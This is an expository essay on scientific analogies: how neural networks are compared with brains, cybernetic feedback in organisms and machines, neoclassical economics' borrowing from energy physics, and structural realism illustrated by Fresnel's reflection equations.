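Researchers usually compare a model with a brain by showing both the same pictures or sentences. They fit a formula that predicts the brain's activity from the activity of the model's units, then test it on new material. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025), Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf did this for more than 600 vision models. With larger models and more training data, the models' choices kept becoming more like those of primates, but their internal activity stopped becoming more like the brain's.

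Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found something similar for language in *From Language to Cognition* (2025). They tested models of eight sizes at 34 stages of training. The models' match with human language areas rose mainly while they were learning the rules of language, and was less closely related to their later gains in knowledge and reasoning. Among models that predict words better than people do, better prediction was no longer associated with a closer match.

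A good match between a language model and brain activity can also have a simple explanation. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined some popular tests of this match and found that untrained language models predicted brain activity surprisingly well. Sentence length and a word's position in the sentence accounted for all of the untrained models' success.

The differences between language models and brains are easier to establish. Language models learn from trillions of words, while a 13-year-old has probably heard fewer than 100 million. Most models' weights stay fixed after training, whereas people keep learning. The models' units also pass numbers to each other in step, while neurons send impulses at irregular times.

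### Neuroscience or engineering

Demis Hassabis and three colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that neuroscience is useful to AI research. Besides convolutional networks, they cited a program that learned to play Atari games partly through experience replay, or going over stored memories of earlier play. They traced this technique to theories of how the hippocampus replays recent events to the rest of the brain. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used it by 1992 to help a program learn more from each trial. The likeness to the hippocampus may have encouraged people to use experience replay, but it was not the only route to the idea.

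Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, took the other side in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), arguing that general methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in people's ideas of how minds work. The history of image recognition mostly supports him. Convolutional networks existed in the 1980s, but they took over the field only after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won a major competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The main changes since the 1980s were the 1.2 million labelled images, fast graphics processors, and some improvements in training.

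Sutton's argument explains the improvement in networks better than it explains why they existed at all. For decades other methods often worked as well or better, and some researchers, including Hinton, kept working on networks largely because they thought the brain must work in a similar way. That belief could motivate them even if it was wrong about impulses, clocks or error signals.

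## Feedback as a common account of machines and organisms

In 1943, the year McCulloch and Pitts compared neurons with logical propositions, three other researchers in the United States compared whole organisms with machines that correct their own errors. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard, Norbert Wiener a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Julian Bigelow an engineer who worked with Wiener on aiming anti-aircraft guns. They compared only what animals and machines do, so they did not need to know how a nerve cell works. Wiener later gave the name *cybernetics*, from the Greek word for a steersman, to the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

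### Correcting an error and over-correcting it

In *negative feedback*, a system responds to its distance from a goal by acting to reduce that distance. Suppose a gun points 10 degrees to the right of its target, and a mechanism repeatedly measures the error and corrects a fraction g of it. Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − g.

| g | 1 − g | Error in degrees (negative means left) | Result |
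|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | settles smoothly |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | overshoots but settles |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | swings grow without limit |

With g at 2.5, the mechanism always turns the gun in the right direction but much too far. Delay makes this worse. If each correction uses a measurement that is one step old, the swings grow whenever g is more than 1, so even a g of 1.5 is too large.

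Engineers call such swings *hunting*. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, recalled that he and Bigelow suspected that the nervous system guides voluntary movement by feedback. Someone picking up a pencil somehow keeps reducing the remaining distance without deciding which muscles to contract. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes patients overshoot when they reach for something and then swing uncontrollably. He immediately named purpose tremor, now usually called intention tremor, which often follows damage to the cerebellum. The patient's hand is steady at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

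The analogy compares voluntary movement to a control mechanism that over-corrects. If Wiener remembered the order of events correctly, he and Bigelow predicted a symptom before they knew that it existed. Their idea also explains why the hand is steady at rest, when it has no error to correct. But tremor in Parkinson's disease is typically worst at rest, and Wiener attributed that to a different set of feedbacks, which maintain posture. Because the idea can accommodate both patterns so easily, it needs a more precise test.

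In 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth used feedback theory to calculate the frequency of clonus, a rhythmic contraction that a tap can start in a cat's loaded thigh muscle. They measured how single impulses pass through the nerves and muscle, then applied the engineers' method for analyzing hunting, the oscillation of a feedback system. They calculated a frequency of about 13.9 contractions per second. The observed frequencies ranged from 7 to 30 but were mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent. It was encouraging, but the range is wide, and the method worked only after they replaced the number of nerve impulses with its logarithm. Wiener admitted that the further experiments they were planning might refute the result.

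Neurologists still connect intention tremor with the cerebellum, but the delay in feedback may matter more than the size of the corrections. In 1993 Chris Miall and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum predicts the result of a movement, so that the brain can correct the movement before sensory feedback arrives. On this view, a patient with a damaged cerebellum has to rely on feedback that is already out of date.

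### How Wiener's wartime predictor performed

An anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach a plane, so gunners had to aim at the plane's future position. According to *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994), Wiener designed his predictor to characterise an enemy pilot's zigzagging flight and forecast his position. Wiener reasoned that a pilot is not completely free to manoeuvre, since too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane. The pilot's past movements might therefore contain statistical regularities that a machine could use.

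Bigelow built a laboratory test in which a person tried to make one spot of light follow another, using a control that deliberately felt wrong. The predictor forecast this person's movements quite well. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, then tried the method on two real flights that the US Army had tracked. In a follow-up letter of January 1943 he counted how often each method would have placed a shell within 40 yards of the plane:

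| Method | Flight 303 | Flight 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a straight line from a fixed earlier position through the present one | 6 | 35 |
| Extend a straight line from the position 10 seconds ago through the present one | 22 | 55 |
| Use the first method with Wiener's statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

The statistical correction greatly improved the first method, but simply updating the earlier position did slightly better, with 77 hits to 72. Wiener had already concluded in December that his method offered no practical improvement.

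Part of the trouble was that Wiener had minimised the average squared error, which he chose because he could solve that problem mathematically. Squaring gives most weight to the largest misses, but a shell that misses by a mile is no worse than one that misses by several hundred yards. In his December test on flight 303, the statistical forecast was closer than the simple one 67% of the time but scored only 43 hits to the simple forecast's 41. He thought the result was poor mainly because a plane has time to change course in 20 seconds.

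The predictor's failure is weak evidence about whether organisms use feedback, because it tested only whether a plane's flight is regular enough to forecast. Engineers went on to use the predictor's mathematics to design filters that separate signals from noise. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had found a similar method slightly earlier, in work that did not involve anti-aircraft guns.

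### Purpose as behaviour controlled by error

Many scientists distrusted *teleology*, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined it in a way that avoids this problem. They called active behaviour *purposeful* if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with another object or event. They called purposeful behaviour *teleological* if it is controlled along the way by the error, the difference between the object's current state and the goal. This error exists in the present, so nothing has to act backwards in time.

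A target-seeking torpedo is teleological in this sense. A clock is not even purposeful, because its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A snake's strike is purposeful but too fast for the snake to correct, so it is not teleological. Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked behaviour by how much prediction it needs. A cat runs towards the place where a mouse will be, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target must also predict the stone's path. They suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in making higher-order predictions.

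In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to the definition of purpose. It seems to include a clock that happens to break down exactly at midnight, since the clock reaches a final condition correlated with another event. It also seems to exclude a search for the fountain of youth, because a fountain that does not exist sends no signals and the searcher cannot get closer to it.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the 1943 paper. They replied that science must recognise purpose from the act itself, whatever performs it, and that people do not differ from machines as objects of scientific study. Taylor answered that this could apply only to other people's purposes, since nobody has to watch his own behaviour to find out what he is trying to do.

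Their reply works if "purpose" is a technical term, which scientists may define as they find useful. But a technical definition cannot show that purpose in the ordinary sense is nothing more than goal-directed behaviour. The 1943 paper introduced purpose by appealing to people's awareness of their own voluntary acts, then left that awareness out of its definition.

### Cannon's homeostasis and Ashby's homeostat

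The physiologist Walter Cannon, Rosenblueth's colleague at Harvard, had studied the body's self-regulation since before the war. In 1926 he introduced the word *homeostasis* for the way the body keeps its internal conditions steady. For example, shivering and sweating keep body temperature within narrow limits. Wiener noted that a change of half a degree Celsius is generally a sign of illness, and that a lasting change of five degrees is hardly compatible with life. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* credits Cannon with seeing that the body can also change the value it aims for, as it does in a fever. Cyberneticists added the idea that a self-regulating circuit carries information, and that the energy involved is unimportant.

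In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine to show how a system might find the right feedback by itself. His *homeostat* had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the current it sent to the others. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch changed that unit's feedback to another of its 25 settings, chosen at random. The four units together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of settings, and the switching continued until all four magnets stayed near the centre. If Ashby reversed a connection, the machine usually switched settings until it reached another stable combination. In the gun example, the equivalent would be a mechanism that starts with a g of 2.5 and keeps changing it until the swings die down.

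Ashby offered the homeostat as a model of how a brain adapts, but he realised its method would be far too slow for a large system. Suppose 1,000 parts each have an even chance of success every second. If all must succeed in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, vastly longer than the age of the universe. If each success is kept while the other parts continue, the average wait is about 11 seconds. A brain that worked this way would therefore need parts that can adapt separately. The homeostat also kept no record of earlier solutions, so it showed how a system can regain stability but not how an animal learns from experience.

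### What biologists kept

The pupil of the eye is a better test of feedback than tremor, because experimenters can change the feedback itself. The pupil normally narrows in bright light, letting in less light. In 1958 Lawrence Stark and Tom Cornsweet shone a very thin beam at the edge of the pupil, so that a slight narrowing blocked nearly all of the beam and a slight widening let it back in. This had the same effect as making g much larger, and the pupil of a healthy eye began to oscillate, as the theory of feedback predicts.

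Suppose a heating system corrects half of any shortfall in temperature each hour, but an open window cools the house by one degree an hour. The house settles two degrees too cold, where the correction balances the loss. Physiologists also use a second kind of feedback, *integral feedback*, which removes this remaining error by adding up past errors, so the correction keeps growing as long as any error is left. In 1972 Arthur Guyton and colleagues published a model of the circulation, with several hundred equations, in which the kidneys control blood pressure this way, removing extra salt and water for as long as the pressure is too high.

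The bacterium *E. coli* uses integral feedback to find food. It swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. If the concentration of a food chemical rises, the bacterium tumbles less and so keeps going the same way. Within minutes it returns to its usual rate of tumbling, even if the concentration stays high, and can then respond to the next change. This happens because one enzyme attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the bacterium's receptors at a roughly constant rate r, while another removes them only from active receptors. In a simple model, the number of tags m changes at the rate

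dm/dt = r − kA

where A is the activity of the receptors, which makes the bacterium tumble, and k measures how quickly that activity leads to the removal of tags. Food lowers A, and tags raise it again. The number of tags stops changing only when A equals r/k, whatever the concentration of food. The tags thus add up the past differences between A and r/k.

Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a more detailed model of this kind in 1997. Two years later, Uri Alon and colleagues varied the amounts of the proteins involved. This changed the bacteria's usual rate of tumbling and the time they took to return to it, but they still returned to it precisely. In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that the model's precision comes from integral feedback, which engineers had long used in machines.

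### Why the equations carry over and the wider claim does not

The same equation can describe a bacterium and a machine because it leaves out what they are made of. The fraction g may describe a motor or a muscle, and in either case the swings grow if g is too large. Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged "deep differences" of structure between organisms and machines. For example, a television camera of the time scanned a picture point by point, while a human eye uses about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods at once. These differences do not affect whether a feedback loop is stable, so the formal analogy holds.

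But Rosenblueth and colleagues also wrote that no qualitative difference between organisms and machines had yet appeared, and some of their followers hoped for one science of mind, machine and society. None of the successful calculations in biology needed this wider claim, and it does not follow from the shared equations, which describe how a system approaches a goal but not where the goal comes from. A man lifting a glass may decide that he isn't thirsty, and the calculation of his hand's error does not explain why. Feedback may well play some part in such a decision, but someone would have to show what error it corrects.

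Wiener himself doubted that cybernetics could do much for the study of society. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to work on social problems. He agreed that societies depend on communication and feedback, but argued that conditions change too quickly to provide long runs of comparable data. Figures for the steel industry before and after the Bessemer process, for instance, describe two different industries. He added that investigators disturb what they study, as when research on the stock market upsets the market. He also rejected the belief that free competition automatically keeps an economy stable.

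### Failure or absorption

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering says that the field flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s and has kept changing since. In a 2010 book on British cybernetics, he stressed that the field had no secure place in universities. Many of its leading figures worked on it outside their main jobs, so they had few ways to train successors. The historian Ronald Kline, in a 2015 book, put more weight on its reputation. The word "cybernetics" came to cover so many things, some of them pseudo-scientific, that researchers began to avoid it. Rivalry also played a part. John McCarthy, who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, later said he had wanted to avoid being associated with cybernetics or having to argue with Wiener.

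These explanations help show why few scientists now call themselves cyberneticists, but not why feedback survived in so many fields when the plan for a single science did not, since both suffered from the same weak institutions and bad reputation. Feedback probably survived because its theory gives a physiologist something to measure, such as the frequency of clonus. Calling a mind or a society a feedback system yields no predictions until someone identifies the goal, the error and the correction, which requires psychology or economics. Each field could therefore take the mathematics it needed and ignore the rest.

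By 1961 Wiener worried that his book would seem "trite and commonplace" because engineers and biologists had already accepted the importance of feedback. He was not a neutral judge, but the later work on pupils and bacteria supports his claim that they had accepted it. The formal analogy was so successful that other fields absorbed it, but the general theory of mind and society failed.

It is less clear how much the comparison with machines helped biology. Cannon had described homeostasis without it, and Taylor pointed out that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had published almost the same account of purpose in 1917. But neither Cannon nor Perry had a way to calculate when a feedback loop would start to oscillate. Engineers did, and Maxwell had begun that work in 1868 with a paper on the governors that control the speed of steam engines.

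## What neoclassical economics took from energy physics

In the early 1870s William Stanley Jevons in England, Carl Menger in Austria and Léon Walras in Switzerland separately proposed that the value of a good depends on its *marginal utility*, the satisfaction that one more unit brings. Water is more useful than diamonds, but most people have so much of it that another glass brings almost no extra satisfaction, so water is cheap. This idea became the foundation of neoclassical economics, which explains prices by the choices of people who try to get the most satisfaction from what they can afford. Jevons and Walras compared these choices with the balance of forces in mechanics, but Menger did not.

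### Buyers as particles

Jevons likened his law of exchange to the law of the lever. Walras (1909), in *Économique et Mécanique*, worked out a similar comparison with a steelyard, a balance whose arms differ in length. Suppose a pound of butter costs five times as much as a loaf of bread. A buyer has spent his money as well as he can when another pound of butter would satisfy a need five times as intense as another loaf would. A steelyard balances when five kilograms on one arm face one kilogram on an arm five times as long. Apart from the choice of letters, Walras wrote the two conditions as

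r₁ dq₁ + r₂ dq₂ = 0 and P₁ ds₁ + P₂ ds₂ = 0

Here r₁ and r₂ are the marginal utilities of the two goods, and dq₁ and dq₂ are small changes in their quantities. P₁ and P₂ are the forces on the two arms, and ds₁ and ds₂ are the small distances the arms move.

The equations for the steelyard and the buyer match, but they express only the condition that a small change brings no gain. The forces on Walras's steelyard stay the same as its arms move, so a balanced beam has no single position of maximum energy. The buyer has a best purchase because each additional loaf matters less to him, which is an assumption about people that Walras could not have got from the steelyard.

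The American economist Irving Fisher went further in his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892). He treated a person as a particle in a space whose axes are quantities of goods, so that someone with three loaves and two pounds of butter is at the point (3, 2). Marginal utility pushes the particle outwards, and the disutility of paying or working for goods pushes it back. His table of equivalents includes these:

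| In mechanics | In economics |
|---|---|
| A particle | An individual |
| Space | Commodity |
| Force | Marginal utility or disutility |
| Work | Disutility |
| Energy | Utility |
| Equilibrium, where opposing forces are equal | Equilibrium, where marginal utility equals marginal disutility |

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, a former engineer, drew the same parallel. He matched applied forces to marginal utility, and the potential function to total utility, which he called *ophelimity*.

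Fisher also got a result from a different physical analogy, a machine he designed from connected water cisterns, in which the water represented goods and the levels settled as prices do in a market. Fisher says that he found his equations for any number of goods and traders by describing this machine, before he had read any mathematical economist except Jevons. The cisterns therefore helped Fisher find the equations, but economics did not need them, because Walras had already published essentially the same equations.

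### Mirowski's charge

In *More Heat Than Light* (1989), the historian of economics Philip Mirowski accused the early neoclassical economists of a "brazen daylight robbery" of energy physics. His charge, as Hands (1992) sets it out in *More Light and Less Heat*, is that they put utility in the place of energy but ignored the conservation of energy. As a comet falls towards the sun, it loses potential energy and gains an equal amount of kinetic energy, so the sum stays constant. If utility corresponds to potential energy and income to kinetic energy, their sum should also be constant. But utility and income have different units, so adding them makes no sense.

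Mirowski thought the mathematics brought in other unwanted assumptions. A climber's potential energy depends on his height and not on the path he took, and he can recover his original potential energy by going back down. If utility behaves the same way, it should not depend on the order in which a person consumes things, and consumption would never change anyone's tastes. Mirowski blamed the borrowed framework for economists' difficulty in explaining how preferences change.

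The missing conservation law is less damaging than it sounds. A ball rolling through syrup to the bottom of a bowl loses mechanical energy, but gravity still has a potential and the ball comes to rest where that potential is lowest. Fisher's table has no row for mass, speed or time. He borrowed the mechanics of bodies at rest, which can use a potential without an exchange between potential and kinetic energy. But he still needed path independence, because a potential exists only if the route makes no difference.

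### Whether choices reveal a utility function

Suppose a person has x loaves and y pounds of butter. Another loaf adds y to his satisfaction, since he enjoys bread only with butter, and he gives no credit to butter by itself. His marginal utilities are then

(y, 0)

A consumer starts with nothing and ends with one loaf of bread and one pound of butter. If he gets the bread first, it adds 0 utility because he has no butter, and the butter then adds 0. If he gets the butter first, it adds 0, but the bread then adds 1. The total is 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so no potential has these marginal utilities as its slopes. If the marginal utilities were instead y for bread and x for butter, where x is the amount of bread and y the amount of butter, both orders would give 1, and the potential would be xy.

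From a person's choices, an economist can infer only the ratio of his marginal utilities, which is the rate at which he will swap one good for the other. Suppose his marginal utilities for x units of bread and y units of butter are (y, 0). As long as he has some butter, he will give up butter freely but will not give up any bread, so he chooses as if he cared only about bread. Dividing both marginal utilities by y leaves their ratio unchanged and gives (1, 0), which has the potential x. A utility function therefore describes his choices, even though his satisfaction depends on the route by which he acquires the goods.

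Mathematicians call such a divisor, or strictly the multiplier 1/y, an *integrating factor*. With two goods and smooth preferences one can always find one, at least locally, but with three it may not exist. Suppose the same person also has coins and values each at 1, so that his marginal utilities are (y, 0, 1). He has one pound of butter, no bread and five coins, and makes four exchanges:

1. He pays one coin for a loaf, which is worth exactly one coin to him while he has the butter.
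2. He gives the butter away, since butter adds nothing by itself.
3. He gives the loaf away, since without butter it is worthless to him.
4. He accepts a pound of butter as a gift.

He is indifferent to each exchange, but he ends up with the same goods as before and four coins instead of five. No utility function can describe these choices, because it would have to give five coins and four coins the same value. The *integrability* problem is the question of whether demand comes from some consistent set of preferences. According to Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, the Italian Giovanni Antonelli had already solved it mathematically in 1886.

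### What mathematicians and physicists told the economists

The mathematician Hermann Laurent denied that anyone could measure satisfaction. Walras put the problem to Henri Poincaré, who replied in 1901 that a person can say he prefers one satisfaction to another but not that it is twice as great. Poincaré thought mathematics could still be applied, and compared satisfaction with temperature before Thomson's absolute scale, when the expansion of any substance could serve as the measure. Walras could likewise use any function that rises with satisfaction, as long as his conclusions did not depend on which one he chose.

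Poincaré was more doubtful about Walras's picture of people. He wrote that mechanics often ignores friction, and that Walras similarly treated people as infinitely selfish and infinitely far-sighted. He could accept the selfishness as a first approximation but had reservations about the far-sightedness. This objection concerns whether the theory would still hold once its idealisations were relaxed, and it applies whether or not the equations came from physics.

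Fisher studied under the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, who took a lively interest in the thesis. Fisher thanked him for "valuable criticism" but did not record what it was. Three pages after the start of his table, Fisher took up the main weakness of the analogy in a section his syllabus lists as "Integration of total utility probably impossible for interrelated utilities". The utilities of bread and butter, for example, are interrelated because the marginal utility of one depends on the quantity of the other.

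Pareto changed his mind more publicly, writing in his *Manual* of 1906 that he and Fisher had both been wrong to think that, in general, one could deduce the value of ophelimity from economic equilibrium. He now started from *indifference curves*, which join combinations of goods that a person likes equally. In *L'economia matematica ed il nuovo manuale del prof. Pareto*, the mathematician Vito Volterra praised Pareto's honesty but pointed out that moving from two goods to three needed more care, since an integrating factor might not exist.

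Pareto responded within months with a theory of cases in which the order of consumption matters. His proof was faulty because he assumed at one point that the order did not matter. Montesano (2006), in *The Paretian Theory of Ophelimity in Closed and Open Cycles*, argues that Pareto cared less about Volterra's conditions than about whether marginal utility was measurable. In 1892 Pareto had imposed a condition that is unnecessary for drawing indifference curves when there are only two goods, and later economists called this a mistake. Suda defends the condition and thinks Pareto needed it because he wanted a total utility that did not depend on the order of consumption.

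### Results that do not depend on the physics

In 1915 the Russian economist Evgeny Slutsky found a test of consistent preferences that uses only prices, incomes and purchases. Take a person who has 100 francs and always spends half on bread at 1 franc and half on butter at 5 francs. He buys 50 loaves and 10 pounds of butter. If butter goes up by 0.1 francs, he needs 1 franc more to afford the same purchases. Given that franc, he spends half of it on bread and buys 0.5 more loaves. If bread goes up by 0.1 francs instead, he needs 5 francs more, spends half of that on butter and buys 0.5 more pounds. For small price changes the two effects are always equal if a utility function describes the person's choices:

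∂x₁/∂p₂ + x₂ ∂x₁/∂M = ∂x₂/∂p₁ + x₁ ∂x₂/∂M

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities, p₁ and p₂ the prices, and M the income. This *Slutsky symmetry* holds whatever scale one uses for utility, and the derivation does not require anything to be conserved over time.

Consumer theory does involve a potential, but not the one in Fisher's table. Hands explains that the symmetry makes a person's purchases, once he has been compensated for price changes, the slopes of an *expenditure function*, the least money he needs to reach a given level of satisfaction. Mirowski's reading of the analogy requires prices themselves to be the slopes of utility, which would take a stronger symmetry. That symmetry would generally imply that someone whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything, which is false. The mathematics of potentials therefore fits consumer theory without any material likeness between utility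 and energy.

In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, some set of prices makes supply match demand in all markets at once. Their proof relies on fixed-point theorems. The simplest of these says that a continuous rule sending every point of a disc to a point of the same disc must leave at least one point where it was. If the rule adjusts prices according to shortages and surpluses, prices that it leaves unchanged represent an equilibrium. The general result does not require utility, because Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1974 that an equilibrium can exist even when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no utility function can describe.

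### From one buyer to a whole market

A proof that equilibrium prices exist does not show that a market will reach them. Economists usually represent the approach to equilibrium by

dp_i/dt = k_i z_i(p)

where p_i is the price of good i, z_i is demand minus supply at the current prices p, and k_i is the speed of adjustment. The price of a good rises when it is scarce and falls when there is too much of it. In the 1940s Paul Samuelson hoped that if such a market was stable, economists could generally work out which way prices would move after a change in tastes or supplies. This holds in special cases but not in general.

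In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu found out why economists could say so little. Even if every buyer has a well-behaved utility function, total demand can follow any pattern, leaving aside prices close to zero, that meets two conditions. Demand must depend continuously on relative prices, and the value of all purchases must equal the value of all sales. For example, a rise in the price of bread makes bakers richer and their customers poorer, so if bakers are fonder of bread, total demand for it may rise with its price.

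There may therefore be many equilibria, or prices may move away from one. In 1960 Herbert Scarf described an economy with three goods whose prices circle the equilibrium forever. A ball rolling downhill through syrup cannot do this, because it would have to return to its starting height. Hands points out that the stronger symmetry, which economists could not accept, would have ruled out such cycles by giving the whole market a potential. The theory is weakest where it differs from the physics, so copying the physics cannot be the direct cause of the weakness. But the likeness to physical equilibrium may have led economists to expect, without good reason, that markets would settle down.

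### Whether the borrowing misdirected economics

Mirowski's critics mostly accept that the borrowing happened but dispute how much it explains. Mouchot (1998), in *A Comment on Philip Mirowski's Analysis of Utility Theory*, says that Jevons, Walras, Pareto and Fisher all mentioned the analogy, but that Mirowski goes beyond their own statements when he treats their model as purely a transposition of physics. Walras wrote his paper on mechanics more than thirty years after he first published his theory, so it is poor evidence of how he found the theory. Better evidence comes from 1872, when Paul Piccard, a professor of mechanics at Lausanne, helped Walras derive demand from the attempt to maximise satisfaction. However, Piccard showed him how to use calculus rather than a theory of energy.

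Hands agrees with Mirowski about the early history, but would say that the energy metaphor "influenced" later economics where Mirowski would say "dominated". Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that self-interest leads people to a good result for everyone, had encouraged economists to expect order in markets long before anyone compared utility with energy. Neoclassical economists were also generally committed to explaining markets by individual choices, and had some evidence about how prices behave.

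The borrowing from energy physics left the theory of the single consumer with a useful formalism whose origin no longer matters, much as MacCullagh's equations for light remained useful without his ether. In the theory of whole markets, it probably added to economists' unjustified confidence that markets are stable, though its influence is hard to separate from Adam Smith's. Economists also used the same formalism to discover how little their assumptions imply, so the claim that the borrowing distorted economics as a whole is too strong.

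Spending data can test the part about consumers. In 1998 Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori examined Canadian households and found that single people's purchases were compatible with Slutsky symmetry but couples' purchases were not. This is the expected result if a utility function describes one person reasonably well but not two people who want different things. If single people's purchases had also violated symmetry, the formalism would be in doubt even for individuals, where it seems most secure.

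Historians could test the charge of distortion by comparing economists who used physics with those who did not. If Menger's followers studied changing tastes and unstable markets much earlier than Walras's followers, that would support Mirowski. If both groups neglected these subjects equally, the cause probably lies elsewhere. Pareto's case counts somewhat against Mirowski, because Pareto used the mechanical analogy and still came to study the order of consumption. The analogy helped him see the assumption that Mirowski says it concealed. Volterra wished that the *Manual* had included an earlier argument of Pareto's about closed cycles, which Volterra compared to physicists' arguments about energy.

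## Structural realism and the survival of equations when theories fall

Physicists gave up Maxwell's vortices and Sommerfeld's elliptical orbits but kept the equations that came with them. A philosophical view called *structural realism* predicts this. It holds that when scientists replace a successful theory, they usually keep its mathematical structure and discard its claims about what things are made of, so the structure is the part to believe. The view grew out of a dispute over whether a theory's success is a reason to think it true.

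### The miracle argument and Laudan's list

Scientific realists say that a theory's success is evidence that it is true. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If nothing like electrons existed, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that so many calculations about them give the right answer.

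Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with a list of twelve theories that he considered successful in their day, although the things they described do not exist. From physics he took the caloric theory, the theory of heat as a vibration, the optical ether, the electromagnetic ether, circular inertia, and the effluvia that once explained static electricity. The others were the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston in chemistry, vital forces in physiology, spontaneous generation, and a geology built around a universal flood. He also gave examples of unsuccessful theories about things that do exist. In the eighteenth century, the atomic theory explained so little that most chemists gave it up.

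Some items on the list are weak. Psillos (1999), in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, counts a theory as successful only if it predicts something its author did not use in building it. He also requires the theory to belong to a mature science, with settled background principles. He doubts that the crystalline spheres pass the first test and thinks the humours fail the second, but he accepts that caloric and the optical ether pass both.

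The optical ether had one striking success. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a French prize competition. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, objected that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which he thought absurd. Waves from all round the edge travel the same distance to the centre, so they arrive in step. François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot.

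### An equation that outlived the ether

In 1989 the British philosopher John Worrall proposed structural realism as a way to accept both arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes his claim that there was "an important element of continuity in the shift from Fresnel to Maxwell". He took the idea from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought science can discover the true relations between things but not what the things are.

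Worrall's example is the set of equations Fresnel found in the early 1820s for how much light a surface reflects. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane of the incoming and reflected rays, the equation is

r = −sin(θ₁ − θ₂)/sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

where r is the height of the reflected wave if the incoming wave has a height of 1, θ₁ is the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and θ₂ is the same angle for the ray inside the glass. The minus sign means that the reflected wave is upside down. The energy of a wave depends on the square of its height, so the glass reflects a fraction r² of the light.

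If the light strikes the surface head-on, Fresnel's reasoning takes only two steps. He thought of light as a sideways movement of the ether, and assumed that the movement must match on the two sides of the surface. If t is the height of the wave in the glass,

1 + r = t

He also assumed that no energy disappears. He supposed that the ether is equally stiff everywhere but n² times as dense in glass, where n is the refractive index. Waves in the glass then travel n times more slowly and, for the same height, carry n times as much energy each second. This gives 1 − r² = nt², and dividing by the first equation leaves

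1 − r = nt

The solution is r = −(n − 1)/(n + 1). For glass with an index of 1.5, r is −0.5/2.5, or −0.2, so the glass reflects r², or 4%, of the light. At 60 degrees from the perpendicular, the full equation gives about 18%.

Maxwell's theory leads to the same two equations without a moving ether at the surface. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, which gives 1 + r = t. The magnetic field must match too. In suitable units, the magnetic field in the glass is n times as strong as the electric field, and in the reflected wave it points the opposite way, so 1 − r = nt. These equations again predict that the glass reflects 4% of the light.

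Fresnel's derivation relied less on the elastic ether than it seems to. When light comes in at an angle and vibrates in the plane of the rays, part of the ether's movement is perpendicular to the surface. Fresnel let this part differ on the two sides, which in a real solid would open a gap or make the two sides overlap. In the late 1830s George Green treated the ether strictly as an elastic solid and got a different, incorrect formula for such light, while MacCullagh got Fresnel's equations from an ether with the same density everywhere. In Maxwell's theory, the perpendicular part of the electric field does differ on the two sides, as the movement had to in Fresnel's derivation.

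Equations rarely survive as completely as Fresnel's. More often the old equation approximates the new one, as Newton's laws of motion approximate Einstein's at low speeds. Worrall accepted this and counted approximate survival as continuity too.

### Newman's objection

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had defended a similar view in 1927. In *A Brief Intro*, Votsis quotes his claim that we can infer a great deal about the structure of the physical world "but not as to its intrinsic character". A year later the mathematician Max Newman replied that knowledge of structure alone amounts to almost nothing.

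Suppose someone claims that there are four unknown things and a relation that links the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth. A spoon, a shoe, a candle and the moon fit this description, because in mathematics any list of pairs is a relation, and we can list the pairs spoon–shoe, shoe–candle and candle–moon. Any other four objects would fit too, so we learn from the claim only that at least four things exist. Likewise, if we know only that some things or other are related as Fresnel's equations require, we know little more than how many things there are.

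Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. One later reply is to count only real relations, such as causation, and rule out arbitrary lists. That excludes the spoon and the moon, but telling which relations are real requires knowing more than structure.

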